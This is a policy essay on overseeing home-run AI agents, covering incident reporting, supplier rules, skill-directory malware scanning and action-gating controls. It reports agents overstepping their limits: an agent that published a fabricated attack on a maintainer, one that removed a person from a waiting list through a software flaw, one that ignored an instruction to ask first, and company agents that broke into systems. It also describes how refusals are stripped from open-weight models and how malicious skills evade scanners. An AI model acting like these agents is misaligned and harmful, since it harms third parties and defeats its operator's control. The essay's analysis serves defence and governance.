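Amateur radio has a well-organised system for reports by observers. The American Radio Relay League (ARRL), the hobby's national association, runs the Volunteer Monitor programme under an agreement with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The programme grew out of cuts at the FCC. In October 2016 Laura Smith, the FCC's lawyer for amateur enforcement, told ARRL that the agency would close 11 more field offices in January and lose 33 field staff (Hollingsworth, Mileshosky and colleagues, *ARRL Official Observer Program Study Committee Final Report and Recommendations*, 2018). Smith would be the only person left to enforce the rules for more than 730,000 licensees.

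Only about a quarter of ARRL's 744 volunteer observers were filing their monthly reports. Hollingsworth and colleagues describe the observers as demoralised because the FCC did not follow up. ARRL closed that scheme and began a new one in January 2020, with a planned maximum of 250 monitors. They would have to pass an exam and an interview about their motives, and reapply at least every three years. They would go by numbers instead of names because offenders had sometimes harassed the old observers.

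A case goes through up to four steps:

1. A monitor listens, notes the times, frequency and call sign, and may record the signal or trace its direction. The monitor does not approach the suspect.
2. ARRL reviews the evidence. For most violations the programme's coordinator then sends an advisory notice, which is an informal attempt to solve the problem.
3. If a serious violation continues, ARRL can refer it to the FCC. Smith wanted evidence covering a month or more, and said the FCC would not act on a single violation.
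4. The FCC decides what to do. It gives these cases priority, and ARRL doesn't have to use the public complaint system, according to ARRL's *Volunteer Monitor Program*.

Ordinary amateurs can also email the coordinator, Riley Hollingsworth, a retired FCC enforcement lawyer. They must include the frequency, date, time and call sign, a description of what they heard, and their own name and contact details. ARRL promises to acknowledge and answer every report.

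The figures for March 2020 come from ARRL's *New Volunteer Monitor Program is Up and Running*, which lists 165 active monitors. The later figures come from ARRL's monthly reports.

| Month | Hours on shortwave (HF) | Hours on higher frequencies | Advisory notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | More than 2,300 | Nearly 2,000 | Not given |
| January 2021 | 2,277 | 2,162 | 11 |
| February 2021 | 1,762 | 2,158 | 10 |
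| March 2021 | 1,394 | 2,515 | 14 |

In the first three months of 2021, monitors listened for about 350 hours for every notice sent. The listening may be useful even when it doesn't lead to a notice, since ARRL also wants amateur radio operators to know that somebody may be listening.

Most of the notices concerned minor matters. ARRL's *January 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) lists five operators who had operated outside their licence class. ARRL's *February 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) describes a warning to a desert racing association in Texas for using amateur frequencies at its races. ARRL's *April 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report Released* (2021) mentions 21 operators whose signals had strayed over the edge of a band during a contest. ARRL's *March 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) includes a notice informing the owner of a remotely controlled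 station that he was responsible for deliberate interference by anyone who used it. The owner of an open Ollama server is in a similar position.

Monitors also report good conduct. The agreement with the FCC calls for this to encourage compliance, according to ARRL's *Volunteer Monitor Program Recognizes Good Operators* (2020). Five of the programme's first 30 open cases were about good operators, and in March 2021 a couple in Pennsylvania received a commendation.

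There is less information about recent years. In October 2025 an amateur with the call sign AK9R summarised July's report on a mailing list. The summary covered beginners transmitting where their licences didn't allow it, somebody playing music on the air, and an operator who had helped new licensees understand antennas, but it didn't include hours. For 2026, ARRL lists a summary for January and marks every later month as pending. All the monitors' places are full, so the programme doesn't seem short of volunteers, but outsiders can't tell whether it is as active as it was in 2021.

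A similar scheme for agents could recruit open-source maintainers and forum moderators, who already see agents' work. The advisory notice is the part most worth copying. In the first months Hollingsworth tried letters, phone calls and emails. The people who answered either stopped the violation or explained it, and none of those cases had to go to the FCC.

But the sender of a notice needs a way to reach the operator, and a message to MJ Rathbun's GitHub account would have reached only the agent. A month of evidence would also have been too much to require, because the agent ran for only six days after it published the attack.

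### Reports from people who were harmed

People harmed by a stranger's agent have no dedicated service for reporting it. They can complain to the site that hosts the agent's account or posts, to a data protection authority if they are in the EU, or to a court. A useful complaint includes a link or screenshot, an explanation of what is false or what the person lost, and anything that identifies the agent. A site can usually only delete a post or ban an account. An EU data protection authority must update the complainant on progress within three months, which is a long time to leave an attack online.

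Some victims don't report an incident because they don't know what happened. The person whom Andrew's agent removed from the gym's waiting list may never have noticed, and probably wouldn't have suspected an agent. Others don't know where to report it, or don't want to draw attention to a damaging claim about themselves. Shambaugh got an answer from the operator by telling his story in public, but few victims have a story that the press will cover.

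Much of the harm is also too small to justify a formal complaint. Shambaugh describes a surge of poor contributions from coding agents, which strains the maintainers who have to review them. Hardly any of these contributions would be worth reporting individually, but together they take up a lot of volunteers' time. The FCC's preference for patterns over single violations would make sense here. A site could let people flag an agent with one click, count the flags against its identifier, and contact the operator after the third flag.

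### Advice as a way to get operators talking

Operators know more than anyone else about what their agents did, but they also have the most to lose by reporting it. Community biology encouraged its members to describe their plans by offering them free advice. In January 2013, DIYbio.org opened a service called Ask a Biosafety Expert. *How It Works* explains that an amateur submitted a question through a web form, a few volunteer experts drafted an answer, and the service published it and emailed the person who had asked.

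One of the first questions came from BioCurious, where a group wanted to print tissue with a homemade machine. The laboratory had ruled out mammalian cells and asked about cells from reptiles or amphibians. An expert replied that the work could be safe at the lowest biosafety level, but warned of skin infections and recommended gloves and diluted bleach. Nothing had gone wrong, but everyone who read the answer learned about the risk.

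According to Bobe (2013), in *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, the service started with three experts and had a backlog by July 2013. By February 2014 it had 14 volunteers, and it answered six questions in the few weeks before March 25, which isn't many for a movement of several thousand people. The backlog suggests that the low number was due partly to the experts' limited time, and not only to a lack of interest.

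Fear probably kept some people from using the service. In August 2014 an amateur who hoped to make bees resistant to viruses worried that ordering the necessary DNA would get them blacklisted and cause them trouble at American airports. They asked about it on the public mailing list, where somebody suggested sending the question to the service's experts. The service accepted anonymous questions but warned that it couldn't guarantee anonymity.

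Advising people from a distance was also difficult. In the closing notice, *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, the organisers write that they often knew little about the person's workspace. An advice line for people who run agents would have less trouble with this, because an operator could send the personality file, the list of scheduled jobs and the log, which is most of what an expert would need. The operator would first have to remove passwords and other people's messages. An operator who asks "My agent nearly emailed my whole address book, how do I stop it?" is also reporting a near miss, and has a selfish reason to do so because they want help.

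An advice line for agents should probably have no power over anyone, because people are likely to be less frank with a board that can stop their project. Just One Giant Lab, the Covid-19 platform, excluded at least one project on ethical grounds, and *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* found that participants disagreed about whether the platform's biosafety board should advise or supervise.

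Advice also has to come early. According to *Trust, but Verify*, the US government once intended its biosecurity advisory board to be available to advise institutions on difficult experiments. The board advised on only a handful of projects, each time after the research had already been done.

Community laboratories have put less effort into recording what goes wrong. *BUGSS Safety Manual* (Burkett and Wonilowicz, 2025) tells members of a Baltimore laboratory to email the safety officer before doing anything that the manual doesn't expressly permit. Members must phone a named contact after a fire or a medical emergency, but the instructions for a biological spill don't include telling anyone, and the manual describes no log of near misses. MakeHaven, a community workshop with a biology room, has a web page for reporting accidents and a separate address for safety concerns.

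The Canadian government has gone further with professional laboratories. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* describes a national system that has collected incident reports since December 2015. Laboratories licensed to handle human pathogens must file these reports, but the law doesn't cover the harmless organisms most amateurs use. When *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* was written, the United States had no anonymous, non-punitive system for reporting incidents, even those involving its most dangerous pathogens.

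### Protection for people who report themselves

Even large companies are slow to report incidents involving their own agents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. A hobbyist has no legal department and may reasonably conclude that it is safer not to report an incident.

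Neither amateur radio nor community biology offers people much protection if they report their own mistakes. American aviation does. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites pilots, mechanics, controllers and anyone else to report hazards and errors. It also covers drone flights, so hobbyists can use it. The reports go to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots:

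1. NASA checks each report for crimes and accidents. It passes these on to the authorities with the person's name attached.
2. For every other report, NASA stamps the strip that identifies the sender and returns it as a receipt. It keeps no copy, and it deletes names and other identifying details from the report.
3. The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone. If it learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record a violation.
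4. The sender can then produce the receipt and avoid a fine or suspension. The violation must have been inadvertent, with no crime, accident or lack of competence involved, and the sender must have a clean record for five years. The report must also have gone in within ten days of the violation, or of when the sender should have known about it.

This gives people a reason to report quickly, before they know whether anyone has noticed. The protection doesn't cover recklessness or accidents, so it applies mostly to near misses and minor errors. The FAA says NASA has never breached a sender's confidentiality. NASA employs active and retired pilots, retired controllers and retired mechanics to run the system, so the people who read the reports understand them.

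The aviation arrangement would need changes for agents. No regulator fines hobbyists for most of what their agents do, so an offer to waive fines would mean little to them. Operators mainly have to fear lawsuits, which the aviation rules don't prevent. Lawmakers could instead bar courts from using a report filed promptly as evidence of carelessness, while leaving victims free to prove their case by other means. American evidence law already treats repairs made after an accident this way. Victims would lose little, because most operators wouldn't write the report without that protection.

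*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends extending companies' mandatory reports to near misses and trying out safe harbours, which protect developers who report early and candidly. Safe harbours would be at least as valuable to hobbyists. A duty to report near misses would be less valuable, because nobody could tell when a hobbyist had ignored it.

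### Where people can report an agent in late 2026

No AI incident reporting scheme requires a private person to report what an agent run at home did. Several accept reports from private people, but their designers had other cases in mind.

| Channel | Who must report | Can a private operator use it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Nobody | Yes, but it relies on published accounts |
| OECD's monitor of AI incidents | Nobody | Mostly only through news coverage |
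| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models and, later, providers of high-risk systems | Not for incident reports, though anyone can complain about a breach of the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Yes, if the event meets a narrow definition |
| Security channels for agent frameworks | Nobody, for a private user | Yes, for flaws in the software |

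The AI Incident Database is the easiest reporting channel to use. According to its page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, it collects harms and near harms, has a public submission page and had reached incident number 1697 by September 2026. The five incidents it featured at that time involved two police officers who misused licence-plate readers, a false entry in a medical record, fake sexual images and a knife attack that the attacker allegedly planned with ChatGPT. All five were based on news stories or an official press release. A near miss known only to the operator has no such source, so the operator would first have to publish an account of it.

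The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs its own monitor of AI incidents to give policymakers evidence. It also has a separate reporting framework in which organisations that develop advanced AI explain how they manage risks. The latest version covers agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, but from those organisations' point of view.

California's SB 53 gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state must also let members of the public report such incidents. But the law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which leaves out the models that most people can run at home. It also defines critical safety incidents narrowly. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, and according to GovAI, Californian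 officials said that this fell below the threshold for a critical safety incident. From the start of 2027, laws in New York and Illinois will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours, with essentially the same definition.

The EU's reporting duty is also uncertain in some cases. Fischer and Presta write that it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI did report it to the EU's AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. None of this covers hobbyists, because they didn't develop the model.

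Security channels are more relevant to home-run agents than the other channels are, because people use them to report flaws in the agent frameworks. GitHub lets a project accept such reports privately, and the hundreds of OpenClaw flaws in public databases show that researchers do send them in. Maintainers can then fix the flaw for everyone, which none of the other channels makes possible. However, these channels are for defects in code. MJ Rathbun's framework seems to have worked as its developers intended, so a maintainer could fairly have closed a report about the attack as outside the project's scope. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to let anyone report security near misses to national response teams, but this channel will have the same limit.

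Open weights widen the gap. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that the developer of an open-weight model often can't see incidents, so reports need to come from the whole supply chain. They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, tools and surroundings instead of the computing power behind its model. They also cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available local models could power a worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. If a hobbyist's machine were the first to catch such a worm, New York's law would not require the hobbyist to tell anyone. Matias and Zhang want the state to reduce the burden of reporting, which seems more promising for private individuals than a new duty to report.

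### A minimal report on MJ Rathbun

An operator could complete a short form in perhaps 15 minutes. This proposed form is filled in with what is now public about the case.

| Question | Answer for MJ Rathbun | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | An agent published a personal attack containing invented details | Anyone |
| When and where? | February 2026, on the agent's own blog, with a link on GitHub | Anyone |
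| Who was harmed, and how? | Shambaugh, who lost privacy, time and some reputation | Shambaugh |
| Which framework and models? | OpenClaw, with unnamed models from several providers | **Only the operator** |
| What were its standing instructions? | A personality file that the agent could edit | **Only the operator** |
| Did anyone order or review the post? | No, according to the operator | **Only the operator** |
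| When did the operator learn of it, and what changed? | The operator told it to act "more professional"; the date is unknown | **Only the operator** |
| Had it come close to this before? | Unknown | **Only the operator** |

Shambaugh and other observers could answer the first three questions within hours. The other five are about why the attack happened and how to prevent another, and the public has partial answers to four of them only because the operator chose to come forward. Nobody seems to have asked the last question. If the agent had drafted hostile replies to other maintainers in the days before the attack, reporting them could have led the operator to change the personality file before anyone was harmed.

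The form can't establish whether the operator is telling the truth about ordering the post. Checking that would require the conversation logs, which may be lost in a restart. GovAI wants rules on which data AI developers must keep after an incident. For hobbyists, a line at the top of the form asking them to copy the logs before switching anything off would serve much of the same purpose.

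## Rules for suppliers and for sites that agents visit

Licences, identifiers and incident reports all require the operator to act. Governments could instead make rules for the suppliers and websites that nearly every operator depends on. A hobbyist gets a model from its publisher, usually through a hosting site, then installs an agent framework and adds skills from a directory. The agent then acts on other people's websites. These organisations are far fewer than the hobbyists, and three families of models dominate home use. A publisher loses most of its control over a model when it releases it, but a website can still refuse an agent's requests.

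### Model publishers before and after release

Publishers have the most influence before release. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, test it, and decide whether to publish it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that after release, a publisher can't see who uses the model, withdraw it, or make anyone install a corrected version. The publisher can still issue warnings, offer better versions, and look for altered copies on public sites.

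According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the refusals that publishers train into a model are much easier to remove if the model is open-weight than if it is closed. Tse and colleagues add that removal often takes little effort and that one person's altered copy can spread to many others, who then need no skill to get a model without refusals. A hobbyist who customises a model with harmless data can also weaken its safeguards by accident.

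Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising, because nobody can reactivate knowledge a model never acquired. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained this way resisted tampering far better, though an agent with a web browser can still look up what its model doesn't know. A more recent paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), casts doubt on one such result. With few resources, its experiments reproduced the apparent resistance in a model trained on unfiltered data, so filtering may contribute little.

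*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no tests of whether the models' safeguards withstand tampering. The only exception it identifies is gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

Built-in safeguards therefore can't be relied on to stop a determined person. They may still help with careless operators, who have no reason to remove them. A publisher could train a small model to ask before it deletes files or writes about a named person, and most hobbyists would leave that safeguard in place. The model might not always ask, though. Summer Yue's agent ignored a direct instruction to ask first.

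Publishers can also release a model in stages. The Chinese developer Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gives defenders some time to prepare, but the publisher loses control once the weights are published. Z.AI co-wrote the framework that presents this release as an example, so the account isn't independent. The framework also recommends only light measures for models well below the frontier, a group that would include nearly every model that fits on a home graphics card.

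### Sites that distribute models

After a model is released, most of the remaining control lies with sites that distribute it, such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope, and with companies that run models for others. A distribution site can remove a model, add a warning or ask people to identify themselves before downloading it. Tse and colleagues count identity checks and monitoring by these companies among the main controls left, but they note that conditions attached to a model often disappear when someone uploads an altered copy.

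Meta tried to restrict downloads of its first LLaMA model in February 2023 by giving the weights only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on a file-sharing network, where anyone could download them without applying.

Hosting sites would learn little about how a model will be used from even a perfect identity check, because an email sorter and a harassment bot can run on the same file. Requiring identity checks for every download would therefore inconvenience many lawful users and stop few people who intend abuse. Sites would do better to remove models that uploaders promote for abuse, which at least keeps those models from people who don't search hard for them.

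### Default settings in agent frameworks

Framework developers have more influence over ordinary hobbyists through their default settings. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* listed "YOLO" mode, in which the agent runs commands without asking, as the default on the operator's own computer. That month, IMDA described OpenClaw's settings as permissive by default.

The June version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* omits the statement about the default. It describes a stricter rule for when a command needs approval and the framework can't reach the operator. The framework then blocks the command unless the operator has chosen otherwise. For coding agents, OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends a compromise called "auto", in which the framework runs commands that the operator has already allowed, sends the others to an automatic reviewer, and turns to a person only after that review.

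The defaults are better for incoming contact. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and don't process the message. Container images, ready-made packages often used on servers, are a deliberate exception and accept outside connections by default.

Requiring approval only for commands also leaves a gap, since an agent can send a message through a connected chat app without running a command. A more useful default would require approval for any action that is hard to reverse, whichever tool the agent uses. IMDA's examples are making payments, deleting important data and messaging outsiders. It suggests asking the agent to "clean up the folder" to see whether it shows a preview and waits for approval, a test that any hobbyist could try.

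The chipmaker NVIDIA offers a stricter set-up called NemoClaw. According to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026), it intercepts the agent's attempts to reach sites that aren't on an approved list and refers them to the operator. This would help against a malicious skill that sends passwords to an unknown server. It might not have helped against MJ Rathbun, because the default list includes GitHub, and the link that agent left for Shambaugh led to a blog on GitHub's free web hosting.

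Developers can also release updates that fix flaws, but an update protects only the people who install it. OpenClaw had released more than 100 updates by late April 2026, according to IMDA. Installing security fixes automatically would protect more people, but they would have to trust the developers with remote access to their machines.

An operator can avoid all of these controls. OpenClaw's security guidance is written for one trusted operator, and a single command turns off approvals on the local machine. This is reasonable for a personal tool, because the settings exist to prevent accidents and anyone who objects to them can edit the code.

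### Scanning skills for malware

A skill directory keeps more control than a model publisher because it can stop offering a skill to new users at any time. ClawHub's early problem was that it had almost no barriers to publishing. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by February 5, 2026, analysts had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. No marketplace tied publishers to a verified identity, so nobody could have told these accounts from honest newcomers in advance.

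The Hacker News (2026) reported that ClawHub began scanning skills that month with VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus engines. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub automatically approves skills rated benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scans daily in case a clean skill becomes harmful. OpenClaw warned from the start that the scans could miss some harmful skills, because harmful instructions in ordinary language don't look like a known virus.

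The share of skills found to be malicious then fell steeply. The first and last rows below come from *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) by Koc, Rivera and colleagues, some of whom work for the OpenClaw Foundation. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) is the source for the middle row.

| Date in 2026 | Skills checked | Malicious | Share | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around February 1 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Audit by the firm Koi Security |
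| April 20 | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% | Program analysis, then manual review |
| May 31 | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% | ClawHub's own automated verdict |

Scanning can't be the only reason for this. The methods differ, and the directory had grown more than twentyfold by April, so the 1,184 skills from February would have made up less than 2% of it even if ClawHub had removed none of them. The April researchers also confirmed three times as many malicious skills as ClawHub's own verdicts showed six weeks later, though moderators may have removed some in between.

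Removal seems to have worked better than the first check. By July 15, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the directory, and everything from the two most prolific malicious publishers was gone. But withdrawing a skill doesn't clean the computers of people who already installed it.

Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six scanners on 886 malicious skills and 591 harmless ones. Several of the scanners can use a language model, and the choice of model made a large difference. These are some of the results:

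| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills blocked | Model cost per skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own fixed rules | 7.4% | 0% | None |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector, fixed rules only | 52.0% | 17.3% | None |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | $0.16 |
| Cisco's skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | $0.0004 |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | $0.001 |
| skill-vetter with GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% | $0.51 |

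ClawHub's 7.4% covers only one of the several scanners it uses. Skill-vetter, a volunteer's project that no directory in the study had adopted, got the best overall result when running on the open-weight model Qwen3.6. At these prices, using that combination to check all 66,157 skills in the April snapshot would cost about $77, so cost is a weak reason for a directory not to scan. With GPT-5.4, the check would cost more than $33,000 and block nearly five times as many harmless skills.

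False alarms are the bigger difficulty, because malicious skills are rare. Suppose 627 of 66,157 skills are malicious, as in April, and a scanner performs as well as skill-vetter did with Qwen3.6. The expected numbers are:

- malicious skills caught: 0.93 × 627 ≈ 583
- harmless skills blocked: 0.063 × 65,530 ≈ 4,130

About seven of every eight blocked skills would then be harmless, and their authors, often hobbyists, would have to appeal. A directory could warn users instead of blocking skills, but users learn to ignore frequent warnings. Yang and colleagues found that SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills they collected. Many false alarms involved ordinary behaviour, such as a phone-call skill sending its access key to the service that had issued it.

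Combining scanners doesn't settle which skills are unsafe, because the scanners look for different things. Koc and colleagues found that 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner, while all three flagged just 0.69% of the directory. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three scanners with two human reviewers and found that the scanners caught between 21.67% and 61.06% of the skills the reviewers thought needed attention. Needing attention is a looser standard than being malicious, and the figures come from a pool of only 276 skills.

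Feedback from other users offers little protection. Xiong and Zhang found that nearly 78% of ClawHub's skills had no stars or comments. They also found signs of privileged access, such as running commands or using passwords, in 85% of the readable skills, so having people review every skill with such access would mean reviewing most of the directory.

Attackers have adapted. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports that some republish the same skill under a new name or account. Others copy a popular skill and add the malicious code later, as TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August. In late November, ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) described a campaign whose files were still in 487 public code repositories. The directory skills.sh listed one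 of the campaign's skills as having passed three security audits. Zahn also found it still listed there, in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*.

A limit on new accounts would make such campaigns harder without affecting many hobbyists. If ClawHub had allowed each new account ten skills, the twelve accounts could have published 120 instead of 1,184. The attackers could have opened more accounts, but each would have had to be at least a week old. Operators can avoid a directory's checks by getting skills elsewhere. SkillsMP indexes more than four million skill files and, according to Yang and colleagues, runs no scanner.

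### DNA orders and radio amplifiers

Controls on suppliers have precedents in biology and radio. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have done both voluntarily since 2009.

A US framework from April 2024 required recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 an executive order called for a replacement within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. As of early 2026, no federal statute required all American sellers to screen orders, although senators had introduced a bill that would. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act.

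Voluntary screening of DNA orders has had gaps. In a test that MIT researchers ran with the FBI's approval, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped pieces of the 1918 influenza virus in response to orders they should have questioned. Screening still makes sense, because most customers can't make long stretches of DNA themselves and must return to a supplier for each new sequence. Someone who has downloaded a model never needs to return to the site, and can copy the model for friends for free. DNA screening is therefore a better precedent for companies that rent out large models, and perhaps for skill directories, than for sites that distribute weights.

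Radio regulators check the product instead of the customer. In the United States, most transmitters need FCC authorisation before anyone can sell them. Amateur transmitters are largely exempt, but amplifiers are not, because Citizens Band users were buying amateur amplifiers to exceed their legal power limit, which is 4 watts for ordinary AM voice signals. Citizens Band is near 27 MHz, just below an amateur band that starts at 28 MHz.

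The FCC therefore certifies an amateur amplifier only if it doesn't amplify at all between 26 and 28 MHz. It also limits the gain, the ratio of output power to input power, to 15 decibels:

gain = 10 × log₁₀(output power / input power)

An amplifier with 15 decibels of gain multiplies its input by about 32, so without the gap in coverage it could boost a Citizens Band radio's 4 watts to roughly 126. The FCC must also refuse certification if a user could easily modify the amplifier to work in the forbidden range. It can also act against shops, and in 2004 it proposed fining a chain of truck stops $125,000 over radios that buyers could easily convert. Illegal amplifiers never disappeared, but the rule made them harder to buy by accident. It also spared hobbyists by exempting licensed amateurs who build their own amplifiers.

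A similar rule could apply to companies that sell computers or subscriptions with an agent already installed. They would have to ship the agent with approvals switched on for irreversible actions, while hobbyists who assemble their own agents at home could choose whether to use them. The rule should not copy the ban on easy modification. Anyone can change an open-source framework in an evening, so banning frameworks that users can easily modify would ban all open-source ones.

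### How open-source projects responded

Websites have an advantage over every supplier because an operator can't replace them with a copy. Someone who wants to contribute to matplotlib has to deal with its maintainers, who at the time of the MJ Rathbun dispute required a human to understand each contribution.

Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now bars agents from opening issues, proposing changes or commenting. People may use AI to understand the existing code, get ideas or translate their comments, but not to solve problems that they couldn't have solved themselves. The maintainers use a form to ask contributors whether and how they used AI. They close AI-generated contributions to the easy issues that they keep for newcomers, and may ban anyone who harms the project or report that person to GitHub.

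Other projects set different limits. The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* bars agents that automate contributions, and SunPy, in *AI Usage*, asks people not to submit work from fully automated tools. NumPy's *AI Policy* makes contributors responsible for their code, requires them to be able to explain it, and forbids them from having AI write the explanation. webpack's *AI Usage Policy*, the most permissive of these, allows any tool as long as a person has read and reviewed the result before asking somebody else to review it.

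Webpack's version seems best suited to agents run at home. It requires operators to do the first review, and those who do can use an agent as much as they like. A complete ban is easier to explain and may suit a project whose volunteers are already overwhelmed, but it treats careful and careless operators alike and gives both a reason to hide their agents.

Enforcement depends on maintainers' judgement in either case. An operator can paste the agent's work into an ordinary account and claim to have read it. Maintainers can ask questions, and a person who doesn't understand the code will often give poor answers, but asking takes the time that the rule was meant to save. Maintainers may also wrongly suspect a beginner whose English or code is slightly awkward. It is hard to measure how well these rules work because maintainers can count only the agents they recognise.

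The terms of GitHub, the code-hosting site, forbid bots from registering accounts, but a person may create a machine account and take responsibility for what it does. In February 2026, GitHub added settings that let projects switch off proposed changes from outsiders or accept them only from existing collaborators. These settings immediately protect volunteers' time, but they also shut out human newcomers. GitHub could instead label machine accounts clearly and let each project choose whether to admit them.

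In the MJ Rathbun affair, GitHub was also the only organisation that could have both suspended the account and taken down the blog, because it hosted both. An operator can avoid that kind of control by publishing from a rented server, although the posts then usually reach fewer people.

### Governing the action instead of the agent

Rules on who may use a site require somebody to recognise an agent. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes instead controlling certain actions at the moment they take effect, whether or not an agent is behind them. The paper compares this to the rules for prescribing controlled drugs, where a prescription is valid only if the doctor has a proper licence and the patient's record has been checked, but nobody monitors the doctor's reasoning.

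The agent can plan however it likes, but it doesn't have the power to carry out a high-risk action. To get one done, it goes through these steps:

1. The agent tells a control program, the hub, what it wants to do. The hub returns a random code for this one request and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects the evidence from independent sources. Each source checks one fact and signs its answer, together with the code and an expiry time, so that the agent can't forge the answer or reuse it later.
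3. The hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule. If anything is missing, the answer is no.
4. If the rule is satisfied, the hub performs the action itself or gives the agent a narrow permit. It records the decision in a log that shows any later tampering.

The gym booking in Australia is a fairly good test. If removing a person from a waiting list had required a signed confirmation from that person's own account, the hub would have refused a removal request from Andrew's agent without one, regardless of which model the agent used, where it ran or whether it disclosed that it was an agent. However, the agent got in through a flaw in the booking software, so the gym would also have to make sure that every route to the waiting list went through the hub. The scheme can't replace that ordinary security work.

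The hub's location matters more for agents run at home than for a company's agents. If the operator runs the hub on the same computer and account as the agent, the operator can change it, and the agent may be able to as well. A hub on a separate machine could still help someone like Yue, who wanted the protection. But an operator who doesn't want it will bypass any hub at home, so only a hub that belongs to the bank, the shop or the mail provider applies to every operator.

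The same weakness affects checks inside the agent's software. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) combines skill scanning with a program that classifies each action just before the agent takes it. On ClawHub's skills, the combined system correctly reported that nearly every skill with an access key handles secrets, but handling secrets was a poor sign of danger. If such a check asked for approval whenever a skill handled secrets, many operators would soon switch it off.

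Speech is the hardest case. MJ Rathbun read public pages, then wrote and published a post, as any blogger might. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that the scheme doesn't stop an agent from reaching a harmful goal through a series of legitimate steps. A hub could demand evidence for claims about named people, but no independent source can certify most such claims, and few people would accept a web host that approved every post in advance.

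The scheme also needs someone to decide which actions are high-risk, and the evidence is only as reliable as its sources. Salfeld-Nebgen considers the time and engineering needed to collect it disproportionate for routine tasks. A bank may find a full hub worthwhile for large transfers. A full hub would be excessive for a gym, which could get most of the benefit by sending the person on the waiting list a message asking them to confirm.

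## Detecting breaches and reaching the operator

A bank or a gym can enforce its own rules on an agent because the agent has to request its services. It is harder to enforce a duty on the operator, such as holding a licence, keeping a log or reading the agent's posts before they go out, because somebody has to notice the breach and then find the person responsible. Radio regulators have been doing this for decades, with more success against amateurs than against Citizens Band users. Internet providers also have some experience of getting households to deal with misbehaving devices.

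### When it pays to comply

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of law-breaking in 1968, and a simple version of it can be applied to home-run agents. Let C be the cost of complying, p the chance of punishment for not complying, F the penalty, and B any benefit that only people who comply receive. Someone who weighs nothing else will comply if

C < p × F + B

Suppose complying with a rule costs a hobbyist $60 a year, mostly in the value of their time. The table shows how large the fine must be before complying is cheaper than breaking the rule, first if complying brings no benefit and then if it brings one worth $55 a year, such as cheaper insurance. All the figures are invented.

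| Chance of punishment | Fine needed with no benefit | Fine needed with a $55 benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $600 | $50 |
| 1 in 100 | $6,000 | $500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $60,000 | $5,000 |

At a 1-in-100 chance of punishment, adding $1,000 to the fine has the same effect as adding $10 to the benefit for complying. Heavy fines, which make up for rare detection in Becker's model, work badly for hobbyists. Few could pay $60,000, and it would be grossly unfair to the one offender in a thousand who had to. The benefit works only if rule-breakers don't receive it. If an insurer takes customers' word about their logs, those who lie get the discount too.

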